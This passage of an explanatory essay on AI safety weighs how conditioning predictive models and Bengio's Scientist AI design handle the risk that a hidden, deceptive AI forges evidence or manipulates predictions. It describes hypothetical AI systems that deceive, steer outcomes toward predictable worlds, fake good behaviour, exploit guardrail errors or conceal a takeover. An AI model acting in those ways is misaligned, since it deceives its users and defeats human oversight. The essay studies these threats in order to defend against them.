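They are more worried that the predicted researchers will conclude that no safe method exists. A careful laboratory that had used its lead over its rivals to build a predictor would then have wasted that lead. So somebody has to estimate beforehand whether a safe method exists, and the predictor can't make that estimate.

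### Assuming safer AI systems

A user who can't exclude AI authors might instead specify in the condition that all the leading laboratories had adopted a safer way of building AI. Hubinger and colleagues mention whole brain emulation, which runs a detailed copy of a human brain on a computer, and imitative amplification, which trains a system to imitate a person who can consult copies of that system. If the method works, the AI systems in the predicted world are less likely to be hostile. However, adding this requirement lowers the condition's natural probability.

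Hubinger and colleagues argue that a condition can include things the user can't arrange in reality, such as close cooperation between laboratories and far more thorough testing. This is their reply to the objection that anyone who knows a safe method should simply use it. The user might also supply announcements that a technique had worked, without describing the technique in detail.

The effect of such an announcement depends on how likely the predictor already considers the technique to work. Suppose laboratories would announce success 90% of the time if the technique worked and 20% of the time if it didn't. The announcement would raise a starting probability of 50% to 82%. A predictor that started at one in 10,000 would still end up below one in 2,000, and would treat the announcement as a mistake or a deception. Hubinger and colleagues conclude that the approach depends on having a very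 good idea of how to align powerful AI, which they didn't think anyone had. They prefer to add it as a backup to a condition meant to exclude AI systems altogether. Lucassen and Hubinger also suggest that friendly AI systems might try to influence predictions, as hostile ones might, but they leave open whether this would help enough to matter.

### A random draw that decides whether anyone reads the output

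A prediction can come true because people act on it. Hubinger and colleagues give the example of traders who consult a model about share prices. If it predicts a fall, they sell and the price falls, but a different prediction might also have come true. A predictor that accounts for its own influence could therefore choose among several accurate predictions, and might pick the one that leads to the most predictable world. That world could be a bad one, since people become easier to predict if they die.

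The proposed remedy is to predict a world in which nobody reads the output. People rarely ignore a powerful predictor, so simply assuming that they do would be suspicious. Instead, users commit to draw a random number from a quantum device and ignore the output if a certain number comes up. They then condition on that number coming up, which a manipulator couldn't influence.

As before, a manipulator could fake the report of the draw. If the predictor is certain that a manipulator would do so, the report multiplies the odds of a manipulator by one over the draw's probability. A user can limit this increase by choosing a more likely draw. If people ignore one output in ten, the odds rise at most tenfold, but a tenth of the outputs are wasted. A one-in-a-million draw wastes almost no outputs but could multiply the odds by a million. People in the predicted world who saw such a rare draw might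 also decide that they were in a simulation and behave oddly.

Other predictors are a more serious problem. Even if nobody reads this predictor's output, people may read the output of another that predicts what this one would have written, so this one can still influence them. Hubinger and colleagues are generally pessimistic about the draw for this reason. They think the user probably has to assume a world without any powerful AI, which means returning to conditions such as export bans and chip shortages.

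Lucassen and Hubinger ask, without answering, whether the same trick could raise the probability of other unlikely conditions. People might commit to carrying out some burdensome plan if a billion-sided die shows a one, and then condition the predictor on that result. For this to work, the predictor would have to believe both that nobody had tampered with the die and that people would keep such a promise.

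### Removing AI-written text from training

If developers removed everything written by AI from the training data, the predictor might learn that its "camera" never shows such text. It could then model a world that contains AI systems and still attribute every document to a person. This would lower the probability it gives to an AI author without requiring the user to assume anything.

Hubinger and colleagues see three difficulties. First, the filter has to be almost perfect, because even a little AI-written text in the data contradicts the rule the predictor is supposed to learn. Second, even with a perfect filter, nobody knows how to control which rule the predictor learns. Third, a manipulator could persuade or trick people into writing what it wanted, so human-written text could still serve the manipulator. They call this objection perhaps the most fatal.

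Lucassen and Hubinger describe a different kind of filtering, which removes whatever makes a manipulator seem likely. That would lower the baseline probability but make the predictor less capable. Tice and colleagues did something similar when they removed most discussion of AI from their training text. Their filter flagged 9.3% of the main training data, which they replaced by repeating some of the remaining data. The resulting model made better choices when it played an AI assistant, but they didn't test whether it assigned a lower probability to a hidden AI. This kind of filtering also removes most of what the predictor would need to know to answer a question about deception by AI systems.

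### Training only on the past

The most drastic way to lower the baseline is to train the predictor only on text from before a cutoff date and ask it only about the years between then and now. The relevant probability is then how likely a manipulator seemed at the cutoff. If that were one in ten million, the abrupt request about deception would carry a risk of about 1% instead of 99%, provided no new manipulator appeared in the meantime. The user can also assume events after the cutoff without contradicting anything in the training data. Self-fulfilling predictions become less of a problem too, since nothing people do today can change what happened ten years ago. Hubinger and colleagues note that this approach requires the predictor to model itself as running in the present, not the past.

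They expected the loss of ability to be significant. Since 2025, several groups have trained language models entirely on historical text, mainly to study history and test how well models generalise. Their results give some idea of how large that loss would be.

The largest such model described so far is talkie, which has 13 billion parameters. In *Introducing talkie*, Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026) report training it on 260 billion tokens of English text from before 1931, including books, newspapers and patents. They also trained a "modern twin" on web text, using the same design and amount of computing. The twin did better on average, but removing questions that would make no sense to someone in 1930 roughly halved the gap. The two models were similar at basic language understanding and arithmetic.

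Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026) trained TypewriterLM on 54 billion tokens dated between 1700 and 1913 and compared it with other models in *A Language Model from 1913*. The table shows each model's accuracy on two multiple-choice tests, one of difficult school science and one of everyday situations, where guessing scores about 25%. It also shows how many historical events from before its cutoff each model could describe and date correctly, and how many later events it knew something about. The two event columns are for versions further trained to answer questions, where these exist.

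| Model | Parameters | Training text | Science | Everyday situations | Earlier events recalled | Later events leaked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TimeCapsuleLLM | 1.2 billion | 1800–1875 | 22.0% | 25.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| GPT-1900 | 3.3 billion | to 1900 | 23.9% | 32.3% | 5.6% | 0.2% |
| TypewriterLM | 7.2 billion | 1700–1913 | 27.9% | 36.1% | 6.2% | 0.6% |
| talkie | 13 billion | to 1930 | 35.6% | 49.8% | 34.5% | 0.9% |
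| GPT-2 XL | 1.6 billion | to 2019 | 28.2% | 48.8% | – | – |
| Qwen3-4B | 4 billion | to 2025 | 51.6% | 65.9% | – | – |

Qwen3-4B, a small modern model, clearly beats talkie with less than a third of its parameters. Part of the difference comes from the wording of the tests. When Luo and colleagues had timeless everyday questions rewritten in older prose, Qwen3-4B's score fell from 66.2% to 54.0%, while talkie scored 52.3%. They didn't rewrite the science questions, which depend more on what people knew in 1930 than on how they wrote.

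Scanning errors explain some of the rest. All the text had to come from paper, and Levine and colleagues found that a model trained on ordinary machine transcriptions learned only 30% as efficiently as one trained on human transcriptions. Simple cleaning raised this to 70%, and they are developing better transcription software. They estimate that they could collect well over a trillion tokens, enough for a model about as capable as the original ChatGPT of 2022. Such a model would be much better than talkie, but far short of the very good predictor that the proposal needs.

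They also tested how far their models could go beyond what people knew in 1930. Given some example Python programs and 100 attempts at each new problem, the historical models solved a few, all with single-line programs or small changes to an example. In the best case, talkie turned a function for encoding a simple cipher into one for decoding it by changing a plus sign to a minus. They also measured how well talkie predicted descriptions of real events. Its predictions got worse after the cutoff, especially for the 1950s and 1960s, and then levelled off. To produce research on deceptive AI, such a model would first have to predict the invention of the computer.

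A possible way to avoid the loss of ability is to train on everything and ask the model to write as if from the past. *Chronologic* (Underwood, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) compared this approach with training only on the past, using 866 questions about the English-speaking world between 1831 and 1930. One test measured which of several answers a model assigned the highest probability. On open-ended questions, this was the authentic historical answer 24.9% of the time for talkie and 13.6% for its modern twin. Training only on the past thus made the model's probabilities more faithful to the period. When models had to write their own answers, commercial models did much better than the historical ones, but they had many other advantages, so only the comparison with the twin isolates the effect of the training text.

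A model that recalls little can't leak much, so the leakage figures in the table are less reassuring than they look. TimeCapsuleLLM, for example, leaked nothing and also recalled nothing. Talkie reproduces facts about Franklin Roosevelt's presidency, the United Nations and the division of Germany, even though Levine and colleagues filtered its training text for anachronisms. Luo and colleagues traced two of TypewriterLM's leaks, about the founding of Czechoslovakia in 1918 and the US Civil Rights Act of 1964, to periodicals that the library catalogue had dated by their first issue. According to the model card *GPT-1900 D34 Physics CLM (Pre-1900 Only)*, the standard GPT-1900 base model includes some data from after 1900.

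Tests of the finished model may not reveal such contamination. Liu (2026), in *Lüshi-1840*, trained a 983-million-parameter model on Chinese books meant to date from before 1840. An audit found later material in the books, but none of the tests on the model detected it. *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026) also reports that an audited Polish collection ending in 1918 may still contain later text.

A capable predictor would infer from a fact about the United Nations that its data reach past 1930, though that fact alone would hardly raise the probability it assigns to a hidden AI. Luo and colleagues report that a language model trained on London texts from 1800 to 1875 still produces phrases such as "Digitized by Google". That phrase in a Victorian book shows that somebody scanned the book long afterwards, in a world with computers. The typical errors of machine transcription are also a clue. A very good predictor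 might therefore infer that it is in the twenty-first century and assign a manipulator a probability appropriate to that period, which would defeat the purpose of the cutoff. The historical models are probably too weak to reason this way, so they can't show how serious the problem would be.

Further training also introduces modern influences. Talkie's recall of earlier events rose from 2.9% to 34.5% after Levine and colleagues trained it to hold conversations, but they used Claude models to judge its answers and to talk with it. They acknowledge that this shapes its behaviour in anachronistic ways, and a smaller version spoke in lists after this training. Luo and colleagues avoided some of this modern influence by allowing only answers made of words from the historical source, plus a short list of common function words. Their model recalled far less, though it was also smaller and had less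 training text.

A more recent cutoff would avoid many of these problems, since the text would be digital from the start and its writers would know about computers and neural networks. *SciTBERT* (2026) describes a separate model of scientific and technical text for every year from 2013 to 2025. It dates each document by the latest time somebody could have written it, which guards against the catalogue error in TypewriterLM. These models fill in missing words but don't write continuations. Luo and colleagues mention families of language models with yearly cutoffs between 2000 and 2024, the largest with 4 billion parameters.

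A cutoff in 2015 would lower the baseline less than one in 1930, because a hidden AI was more plausible by then, and it would leave only about eleven years to predict. The best date depends on how quickly the predictor's ability and the probability it assigns to a hidden AI each grow with later data, which Lucassen and Hubinger list among their open questions. In January 2023, Hubinger and colleagues suggested building datasets from the text then available that would be rich enough to train capable models for years to come. A dataset completed at that time would have contained much less AI-written text than one completed today.

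## Whether conditioning on facts instead of documents escapes the tradeoff

The proposals so far all condition on documents, which a novelist, a hoaxer or a manipulator could also have written. Yoshua Bengio wants to build a predictor that users could condition directly on a fact. This might remove much of the danger of improbable conditions, because faking the report of a discovery is much easier than making the discovery.

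Bengio calls the design Scientist AI, and in June 2025 he launched a nonprofit, LawZero, to develop it. The two main papers are about keeping AI systems from acquiring goals of their own. Neither discusses the usefulness-plausibility tradeoff by name, so any account of how the design affects it is an inference.

### A world model and an inference machine

Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, divide the system into two parts. A *world model* produces theories that explain the data through causes and effects, written in ordinary or formal language. A theory gets more weight the better it predicts the data and, as in Solomonoff induction, the shorter it is. An *inference machine* then takes a question X and a possible answer Y, and gives the probability of Y by averaging over the theories:

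P(Y | X, data) = sum over T of P(T | X, data) × P(Y | X, T)

Suppose two theories explain the data about a new drug equally well. One implies that the drug is harmless, and the other that it kills a fifth of patients. Averaging their predictions gives a 10% risk of death. Ordinary training often produces a system that uses only one theory, and a system that happened to use the first would predict that the drug is harmless.

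Nobody can add up all possible theories, so a neural network must learn to approximate the sum, partly from examples that the world model generates. Bengio and colleagues compare this to Go, whose rules fit on a page but which takes a large network to play well. Because the training objective has only one best solution, they expect more computing power to bring the network closer to the correct probabilities and so make it safer.

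### Separating a claim from the fact it asserts

A language model learns from text in which true statements, lies and guesses look alike. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, would first rewrite all the training data as statements that are certainly true. They call the results *epistemically contextualized* statements, and each takes one of two forms:

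- A *factual observation* gives a direct measurement, the output of a program that someone has run, or a proven statement.
- A *communication act* says that a named source said something, with the place and date.

One of their examples is a claim by the Flat Earth Society that the Earth constantly accelerates upwards. The claim is false, but the society did make it, and the record contains only that fact. Similarly, "Hello!" is neither true nor false, but it can be true that Bengio said it. Most text, including the claims in scientific papers, would become communication acts.

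That leaves few plain facts to learn from. So when a record shows that an author wrote X, the system must treat "X is true" as one possible cause of the record, alongside others such as a wish to deceive, and estimate the probability that X is true. A component called the Explainer generates the other possible causes.

Suppose three independent laboratories report that a compound dissolves in water. Each would report this 90% of the time if it were true and 5% of the time if it were false. If the predictor starts at even odds, the three reports raise the odds to 18³, or about 5,800 to 1. If all three laboratories copied one press release, the odds rise only to 18 to 1. To explain the reports well, the predictor has to keep track of both the compound and the laboratories.

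After training, a user can ask about X itself instead of asking whether a person would say X. In the talk *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK*, Bengio (2025) explains that the answer should then reveal what the system believes, not only what a person would say. This aims to avoid the problem in the diamond thought experiment, where a component could learn to report what a human viewer would conclude. Bengio calls it a partial solution because the system might still withhold something it knows, but the hope is that it will be right when it is confident.

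### What the safety argument proves

The training target is the probability of Y given X and all the records D, starting from a broad prior P₀:

target(Y | X) = P₀(Y | X, D)

The training score must reach its best value only when the predictor matches this target on every question. Training must also never reward the predictor for the effects of its answers, so developers can't use reinforcement learning on real-world outcomes. They can't even choose between saved versions by their accuracy after release, because a prediction can come true by influencing people.

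The 2026 paper illustrates the intended neutrality with a number that moves up or down by one at each step, and the published prediction slightly changes the odds. Swapping up and down leaves the setup unchanged. A neutral predictor therefore can't steer the number towards +5 from both sides, since that would favour +5 over −5. It could still steer the number towards zero, because the swap leaves zero in place.

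When people use the system, an additional check called a *guardrail* uses the predictor to estimate how much releasing an answer would raise the odds of a specified harm, compared with withholding it. The guardrail blocks the answer if the increase is too large. A predictor counts as dangerous if, even with the guardrail in place, its answers would raise the odds of that harm beyond a set limit.

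The main theorem bounds the probability that training produces such a predictor. Group all possible predictors by their training score. Let R be the largest share of dangerous predictors in any group when the network has random initial settings, and let C be the most that training can multiply that share within a group. Then at every stage of training

P(dangerous) = sum over groups g of P(g) × P(dangerous | g) ≤ C × R

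because the probabilities of the groups add up to one. If R were one in a trillion and C were 1,000, the probability would be at most one in a billion. If C could reach a trillion, the theorem would guarantee nothing.

LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) presents this work as a formal safety case, but the case depends almost entirely on whether R and C are small. Bengio and colleagues argue that R is small because serious harm takes many coordinated errors. In their example, a guardrail for a mental-health chatbot would have to wrongly approve 100 messages to each of 100 users to cause such harm. If 1% of predictors made any given error and the errors were independent, the share making all 10,000 would be 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰. They say that this is only an illustration and that the theorem doesn't assume independence. But the estimate depends heavily on independence, because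 a network that had wrongly learned that one style of conversation is harmless could make all 10,000 errors together, and the share of such networks could be anything up to 1%.

They argue that C is small because training never rewards harmful effects and so does not favor dangerous predictors. Nobody can compute C or R in practice. Finding many dangerous predictors with similar scores would refute the claim that R is small, but failing to find them wouldn't prove it.

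The argument also assumes that a perfect predictor behind the guardrail would be safe, and that nobody chose the data to steer the result. It doesn't cover honest mistakes, deliberate misuse or interacting predictors. A simpler result in an appendix, which doesn't need C, shows that a system that gets ever closer to the target becomes as safe as the target, but not that it is safe at earlier stages.

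### What assuming a fact would fix

If a user could condition on X itself instead of a document reporting X, several of the ways a predictor can end up predicting an unintended world would disappear. The predictor couldn't explain X as fiction, parody or a hoax, because those only explain why a text exists. It would also have no reason to consider whether the user had typed the condition, since the question would come through a separate input instead of being presented as a document. The design also avoids the mistake of the model that guesses "Maxwell" and then takes its own guess as evidence, because it treats its published answers as interventions.

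The effect on the manipulator is larger. The condition still multiplies the odds of a manipulator by s / x, where x is the natural probability of X. But s is now the chance that X is really true in a world with a manipulator, instead of the chance that the manipulator would stage reports of it. In the earlier request for a confirmed method of detecting deception by AI systems, the natural probability was one in 100,000, the baseline was one in 1,000, and the risk was 99% when the user supplied a news report. Worlds with a hidden AI may have more advanced research. If such a method exists in one in 10,000 of them, the odds of a manipulator are 1 to 100, and the risk is about 1%.

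The user could also condition on there being no hidden AI. If the probability of a hidden AI is one in 1,000, this condition adds only 0.0014 bits of improbability, and in principle it removes the risk of manipulation by one. Conditioning on a document can't do this, because a hidden AI could write a document certifying that none exists. The user could also ask the predictor how likely a hidden AI is.

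All of this depends on the factual form meaning the same thing to the predictor as it does to the user. Asked which part of the plan might be hardest, Bengio named the risk that these meanings drift. According to the 2026 paper, a statement's links to its paraphrases, translations and contradictions, and to direct measurements, should keep its meaning from drifting. That is plausible for ordinary statements, which have many such links.

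Conditioning on facts is less certain to escape the tradeoff when the conditions are extraordinary. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) warns that rewarding true answers in training may still produce an agent that answers dishonestly outside the situations it was trained on. Scientist AI isn't meant to be an agent, but improbable conditions would also take it outside its training situations. If a user sees a 5% chance that the predictor takes "X is true" to mean "a careful reader would conclude X", the risk from the manipulator returns in those cases. The request about deception then carries a risk of at least about 5%, which is far lower than 99% but still twice the risk of the earlier mild request for a year's progress.

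### What improbable facts would still do

A fact can be true for reasons the user didn't intend. Suppose a predictor assigns a 2% probability to a major AI accident in the next few years. It assigns a 40% probability to a worldwide ban on AI research if there is an accident, and 0.2% if there isn't. The overall probability of a ban is then about 1%, and 80% of the worlds with a ban have had an accident. A user who conditions on the ban will mostly get predictions about a world recovering from a disaster, even though no document is fake and the predictor is working correctly.

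The user can also assume that there was no accident, which lowers the probability of the condition to about one in 500. An intervention might work better. The theories in Scientist AI describe causes, so a user might ask what would follow if governments imposed a ban while everything up to that point stayed the same. In 2025, Bengio and colleagues said the design would allow such hypothetical questions, but the 2026 paper requires the predictor to handle only interventions on its own published answers.

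Conditions that contradict the records, such as Jermyn's ban on AI research in 2000, are worse. The ban isn't strictly impossible, because we know about later AI research mostly from what people have said or written, and they might all have been lying. But if the user assumes the ban as a fact, the only worlds left are ones with deception on an enormous scale, which brings back something very like the manipulator.

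If a factual observation rules out the condition, the condition has probability zero, and the calculation has no answer because it divides zero by zero. Bengio and colleagues consider this dangerous because any output would satisfy the training objective, so a hidden goal could determine which one appears. They propose detecting and refusing such questions. They also suggest refusing questions whose premise is very improbable, especially if harm could result, because numerical errors might create loopholes. Their proposal therefore also limits how improbable a condition may be, but for reasons unrelated to forged documents.

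Small errors also matter more when a condition is rare. The probability of Y given X is the probability of both X and Y divided by the probability of X. If each estimate can be wrong by one in a million, the result is reliable when X has a probability of one in ten but meaningless when X has a probability of one in a million. A network that estimates the conditional probability directly doesn't do this division, but it still has little evidence about what happens when a rare X is true.

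The 2026 paper's accuracy claim holds on average over the questions people ask, and Bengio and colleagues note that the predictor may still be overconfident on some rare ones. Suppose one question in 1,000 has an extremely improbable premise, and the predictor is confidently wrong about half of those. These errors affect only one question in 2,000, but a user who asks only questions of this kind gets a wrong answer about half the time. The 2025 design would generate extra training examples of rare situations, as developers of self-driving cars already do. This should help where the theories are sound, but an improbable premise often depends on the parts of a theory that people have tested least.

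A final danger, a version of the malign prior argument, is that a theory could fit the data but contain a hidden agenda. Bengio and colleagues reply that an agenda makes a theory longer, and that ten extra bits reduce its weight by a factor of 1,024. They expect a real agenda to need many more. But the penalty is fixed, and it works like a baseline probability. A theory in which someone makes X true on purpose could overcome a 10-bit penalty once the probability of X falls below about one in 1,000, and a 30-bit penalty once it falls below one in a billion.

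The 2026 paper adds that asking the predictor about its explanations should reveal such a theory. If the predictor assigned significant probability to a hidden agent, its estimates of harm would rise and the guardrail would block more answers, so the user would be safer but would not get the research.

### Whether it needs improbable conditions at all

Most of the proposed uses concern the actual world. A scientist might ask whether a compound is toxic, given everything known about it. To suggest an experiment, the system would draw a theory in proportion to its probability, so it would rarely pick a far-fetched one. It would then assume the theory is correct and simulate the result, repeating this process to find the experiment that best distinguishes the theories.

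The guardrail doesn't need improbable conditions either. An AI agent proposes an action, and the predictor estimates the chance of harm if the agent takes it. Because the agent has just proposed the action, the premise isn't far-fetched, even if the action is unfamiliar. *AI Safety* (2026) describes a wider guardrail architecture that would compare the predictions with fixed thresholds and add independent verification and human approval.

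Finding new ideas is harder. Hubinger and colleagues planned to get them by predicting what people would produce if they had more time to think. Scientist AI would have to propose many candidate theories and judge each one. It would no longer condition on an improbable situation, but each candidate would be unlikely to be true. Suppose ten of a billion candidates are true, and the predictor recognises all ten but is also wrongly confident about one false candidate in a million. The search returns ten true theories and about 1,000 false ones.

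The same arithmetic applies to selecting the best outputs of a language model, but the consequences here are milder. Unlike a manipulator's errors, the false theories are not chosen to mislead the reader, and experiments or proofs can rule out many of these theories. If Scientist AI worked as intended, it would therefore avoid much of the tradeoff on questions that people can check. Its advantage would be smaller for research that nobody can test before relying on it, which includes much of alignment research.

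### Agents, cost and timing

One objection is that competitive AI systems have to act, for example by running experiments and using tools. Bengio and colleagues would put the goals in ordinary program code that people can inspect, and this code would call a predictor that has no goals. By April 2026 Bengio believed developers could turn the same predictor into a capable agent without losing its safety guarantees, but the 2026 paper leaves the safety of such agents to future work.

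If the code conditioned on success and queried the predictor for the action that came before, it would repeat the mistake of the agents that copied lucky gamblers. If it instead queried the effect of each possible action in turn, it wouldn't need an improbable condition, but it would be searching for actions that score well and might find the ones whose dangers the predictor underestimates. Bengio acknowledges that developers must also design agents not to exploit errors in the guardrail, and says he has plans for this.

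Someone must also define harm. Bengio says societies should decide, preferably by democratic means. The 2026 paper acknowledges that a definition able to withstand strong optimisation would arguably solve alignment by itself. It argues that an imperfect definition is enough here, because the definition affects only the guardrail and training never optimises against it. This argument is weaker when an agent searches for actions the guardrail will accept.

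Bengio told the career-advice nonprofit 80,000 Hours in an interview that the approach only requires changing the training objective and how developers process the data. Both changes are large. The 2026 paper lists requirements for rewriting the data but gives no finished method. The 2025 paper notes that researchers had tried the proposed methods for weighing theories only on short theories in narrow fields, with networks much smaller than the leading models.

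Critics also argue that Scientist AI may arrive too late to matter, because leading AI systems improve so quickly and are so expensive to match. Two features of the design strengthen this objection. A guardrail has to be at least as capable as the AI it checks, so a small, cheap version couldn't check the most powerful agents. The full design also can't start from an existing language model, because such a model has already learned to imitate people.

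Bengio and colleagues reply that their predictor could use the same data, network designs and computing power as an ordinary language model without losing predictive ability. They call this an engineering requirement and haven't yet shown that current training methods meet it. The 2025 plan also includes a short-term stage, in which developers adapt an existing language model to serve as a guardrail while work on the full system continues. That version could be ready much sooner, but it would keep the tendency to imitate that the full design is meant to avoid, so the safety argument wouldn't cover it.

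Bengio told Fortune (2026) in January that his optimism had risen "by a big margin" over the past year. The theory has advanced since then, but the strongest evidence for this approach would be a trained predictor that distinguishes "X is true" from "people say X" on questions far from its training data.

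## How proponents and skeptics disagree about the usable range

Nobody has yet trained a predictor that takes facts as its conditions, so for now users have to work with documents. The original proposal then needs a *usable range*, a set of conditions improbable enough to be useful and probable enough to be faithful. Stated exactly, the claim in dispute is that at least one condition c meets both of these requirements:

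usefulness of c ≥ U

P(W | c) ≥ 1 − r

Here U is the smallest improvement in research that would noticeably reduce the danger from AI, W is the intended world, and r is the highest risk of an unfaithful output that the user will accept. Either requirement is easy to meet alone. A request for next month's forum posts is faithful and changes little, while a finished theory of alignment would change a great deal if anyone could trust it. To believe that some condition meets both, a proponent has to accept five premises:

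1. The most capable AI systems are predictors, and they still predict well under conditions unlike their training data.
2. Users can tell which world their condition has produced.
3. Research at the best human level is enough to help make the next systems safe.
4. The predictor considers a hidden AI unlikely enough that users can ask for such research.
5. Developers use predictors carefully, and soon enough to matter.

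Hubinger and colleagues defended all five in 2023, though they called careful and timely use one of the largest difficulties with their approach.

### Whether capable systems are still predictors

On part of this, the original group has become more confident. Hubinger (2025), in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, returns to a forecast from the 2023 paper, that training on prediction alone would produce a predictor rather than an agent, however large the model became. He thinks later models have largely borne it out. Early in 2024 he put the chance of a catastrophe from pre-training by itself at 5–10%, and by November 2025 he had lowered it to 1–5%. (Hubinger leads the alignment stress-testing team at Anthropic, according to Transformer's *No, alignment isn’t solved*.)

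Some skeptics accept the conclusion for today's models but doubt the reason for it. The 2023 paper relied heavily on prediction being a simple goal. A critic in a later forum discussion asked why "predict text collected in exactly this way" should be easier to learn than "do what raters rewarded in exactly this way". The critic also thought a hidden agenda would be plausible, with perhaps a 5% chance, if pre-training alone produced systems able to replace all human experts, because such a model would have to do a lot of reasoning that we can't see. The proposal needs a predictor of roughly that quality, but the reassuring evidence comes from weaker models.

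Another objection is that predicting human text is harder than being human. A predictor has to anticipate every author rather than be one of them, so there is little reason to expect it to think as people do. This wouldn't matter if its predictions were accurate, but it removes one reason to trust them when nobody can check their accuracy.

A model that predicts ordinary text well may still do badly when the prompt describes something extraordinary. *Strategy For Conditioning Generative Models* assumes that the model generalises as far as its users need. In *Conditioning Generative Models*, Jermyn wrote that most of the exciting uses become much less plausible if the model fails under arbitrary conditions or can't cover long periods.

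One commenter on that post thought the approach would fail, arguing that no system could accurately model the whole planet over two thousand years and that a capable one would account for this. It would compare many partial models of the world, as a good futurist does, and write the most plausible textbook it could. The ban on AI research and the patient researchers would then only influence the textbook it invented, and the commenter saw no reason this would be safer than asking for the textbook directly.

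Jermyn replied that he meant "simulation" loosely. He imagined a model that represents human thought in detail and physics only roughly, and whose predictions look as if they came from a simulation. He also wouldn't ask the model a question directly, because a predictor returns likely text, which may not be true. This explains why a direct question works poorly, but it doesn't show that an elaborate condition does what the user wants. The experiments on altered rules suggest that models follow an unusual condition only partly.

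### Knowing which world a condition has produced

Hudson's *The Case for Predictive Models* (2024) tried to revive interest in the approach a little over a year after the paper. The most detailed criticism of the method in these discussions is in the comments on Hudson's piece, where one reader compared conditioning with ordinary training on human feedback. The reader argued that careful conditioning does better only if models generalise almost exactly as the theory describes and users know which condition their prompt imposes. Users who try prompt after prompt and keep whichever gives better-looking outputs don't know which condition they are imposing. They are selecting on results without understanding them, as in reinforcement learning, and lose the advantage that was supposed to make conditioning safer.

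This objection is stronger than it may look, because choosing the best of 1,000 prompts by their outputs can add about 10 bits of selection that don't appear in the winning prompt's wording. The user may believe their assumption is mild when it is in effect quite improbable. The reader also doubted that conditions people can understand would get as much out of a model as training does.

Hudson mostly agreed about current models but thought the case for the approach rests on future ones. Anyone who uses a powerful predictor will have to consider that its observations may have been manipulated, and training on human feedback also becomes riskier as models get better at faking good behaviour. Hudson added that unlikely hypotheticals come with the conditioning approach, not with predictive models in general. A person could draw up a plan, have a predictor forecast the result, and judge the forecast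 themselves. The predictor would be useful as long as it forecast better than people do. This position is sensible, but it gives up most of the improbable conditions in order to keep the predictor.

A related complaint is that the most likely text that fits a condition is rarely the best. A paper by a distinguished researcher, for example, is usually one of that researcher's ordinary papers. Proponents can answer that users should draw many samples and choose the best, and that conditioning suits this well. Steiner argues in *Take 13 RLHF bad conditioning good* that conditioning is meant to preserve the whole range of human responses, while reinforcement learning with a weak KL penalty removes variation.

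The formula for the ideal trained model shows how training can differ from conditioning. Suppose two answers are equally likely at first, and a rater would call one good 90% of the time and the other 60%. Conditioning on a good rating gives them probabilities of 60% and 40%. If the score is the logarithm of the chance of a good rating, training with β = 1 gives the same result. With β = 0.1, training raises the ratio between the answers to the tenth power, so the first answer gets 98%, even if the second is the one with the new idea.

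Sifting through continuations still requires someone who can tell which are good. Steiner's example is output that is hard to specify but that a person can pick out from several continuations. Much alignment research isn't like that, and a reader who can't tell a sound argument from a merely impressive one will tend to pick the impressive one.

Users could worry less about which author a model predicts if a computer checked all of the model's output. Hubinger and colleagues considered accepting only machine-checkable proofs but rejected this as a general solution. They argued that almost none of what people want from a powerful AI can be verified with known methods, and that a hostile author might exploit flaws in the checker or influence whoever reads the proof. They therefore treated every output from a predicted malign superintelligence as fatal. That seems too strict for mathematics,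 where machine checking has become far more practical since 2023, but it is reasonable for advice on building an AI system, which nobody can reduce to a theorem.

### Whether the best human work would be enough

Proponents accept that the usable range ends at the max-human level, and hope that research of that quality will be enough to align more capable systems.

The 2023 paper also lists uses that require much less from a predictor than a theory of alignment. A developer about to release a powerful AI could ask the predictor what the world will look like afterwards. A forecast that all will be well would not be trustworthy, because a misaligned AI could make everything look well. A forecast of ruin is more believable and might persuade the developer to stop. The condition that the AI is released is also quite likely, since the developer already plans to release it. The method would miss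 any AI that could hide the fact that it had taken over.

Another use is to test which arguments would convince other developers to slow down or join forces, by predicting a few days ahead. Hubinger and colleagues consider this still quite risky and warn against using it to spread claims that might be false. They also mention using predicted technology in unrelated fields to earn money for safety research. None of these uses would solve alignment by itself, but each lowers U, which makes the usable range easier to find.

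In his 2025 post, Hubinger still calls having AI systems do alignment research a very good plan, but he gives reasons why people can't leave the hard parts to them. Automation will probably be gradual, with people still heavily involved when the hard problems arrive. Developers have to align the automated researcher first, and they need to have worked on the problems themselves to know what to ask it for and how well it is doing. A race between companies may also leave too little time for the answers. If these points are right, a predictor that writes excellent papers would help but would not be enough.

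Hudson's critic raised another objection to the premise. Suppose a model could speed up safety research tenfold if developers drew out everything it can do. Careful conditioning draws out less, so its users would have to wait for a more capable model to get the same benefit. More capable models are more dangerous, so waiting could make things worse even if every developer agreed to it. Hudson replied that developers will build the larger models anyway. The critic is right if ordinary methods are safe enough for the earlier model, but otherwise developers couldn't safely get the tenfold speed-up in the first place.

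### Safe only if the future was already safe

Perhaps the hardest objection, which Hubinger and colleagues raised themselves, is that predicting the coming years is safe only if those years were going to be safe anyway. To use invented figures, suppose people need ten more years of research to make AI safe, and each year brings a 5% chance that somebody builds a misaligned AI first. The chance that this happens before the research is finished is about 40%. If a user asks a predictor for the same ten years of research with no special condition, there is also a 40% chance that the research comes from a world with misaligned AI, so the risk is no lower. Ten separate one-year requests don't help if their risks are independent, since the chance that at least one goes wrong is again 40%.

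Now suppose the user adds a condition with a natural probability of one in 20 that cuts the yearly chance to 1%. The total risk depends heavily on the baseline probability of a manipulator:

| Baseline probability | Risk that a manipulator staged the condition | Total risk over ten years |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 2% | 11% |
| 1 in 50 | 29% | 36% |

Prediction removes nearly three-quarters of the danger at the lower baseline but hardly any at the higher one. The objection therefore succeeds against unconditioned prediction of the whole research programme, and against conditioning when the predictor thinks a hidden AI is fairly likely. The proposal could still work between these two cases.

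The argument also assumes that whatever causes disaster in a predicted future would corrupt the research written there. In some futures, researchers may finish in time but developers may ignore them. A prediction of such a future would still contain honest research, and readers today would get it ten years early. The predicted researchers only have to write an answer down, not get developers to use it, and this matters most in these futures.

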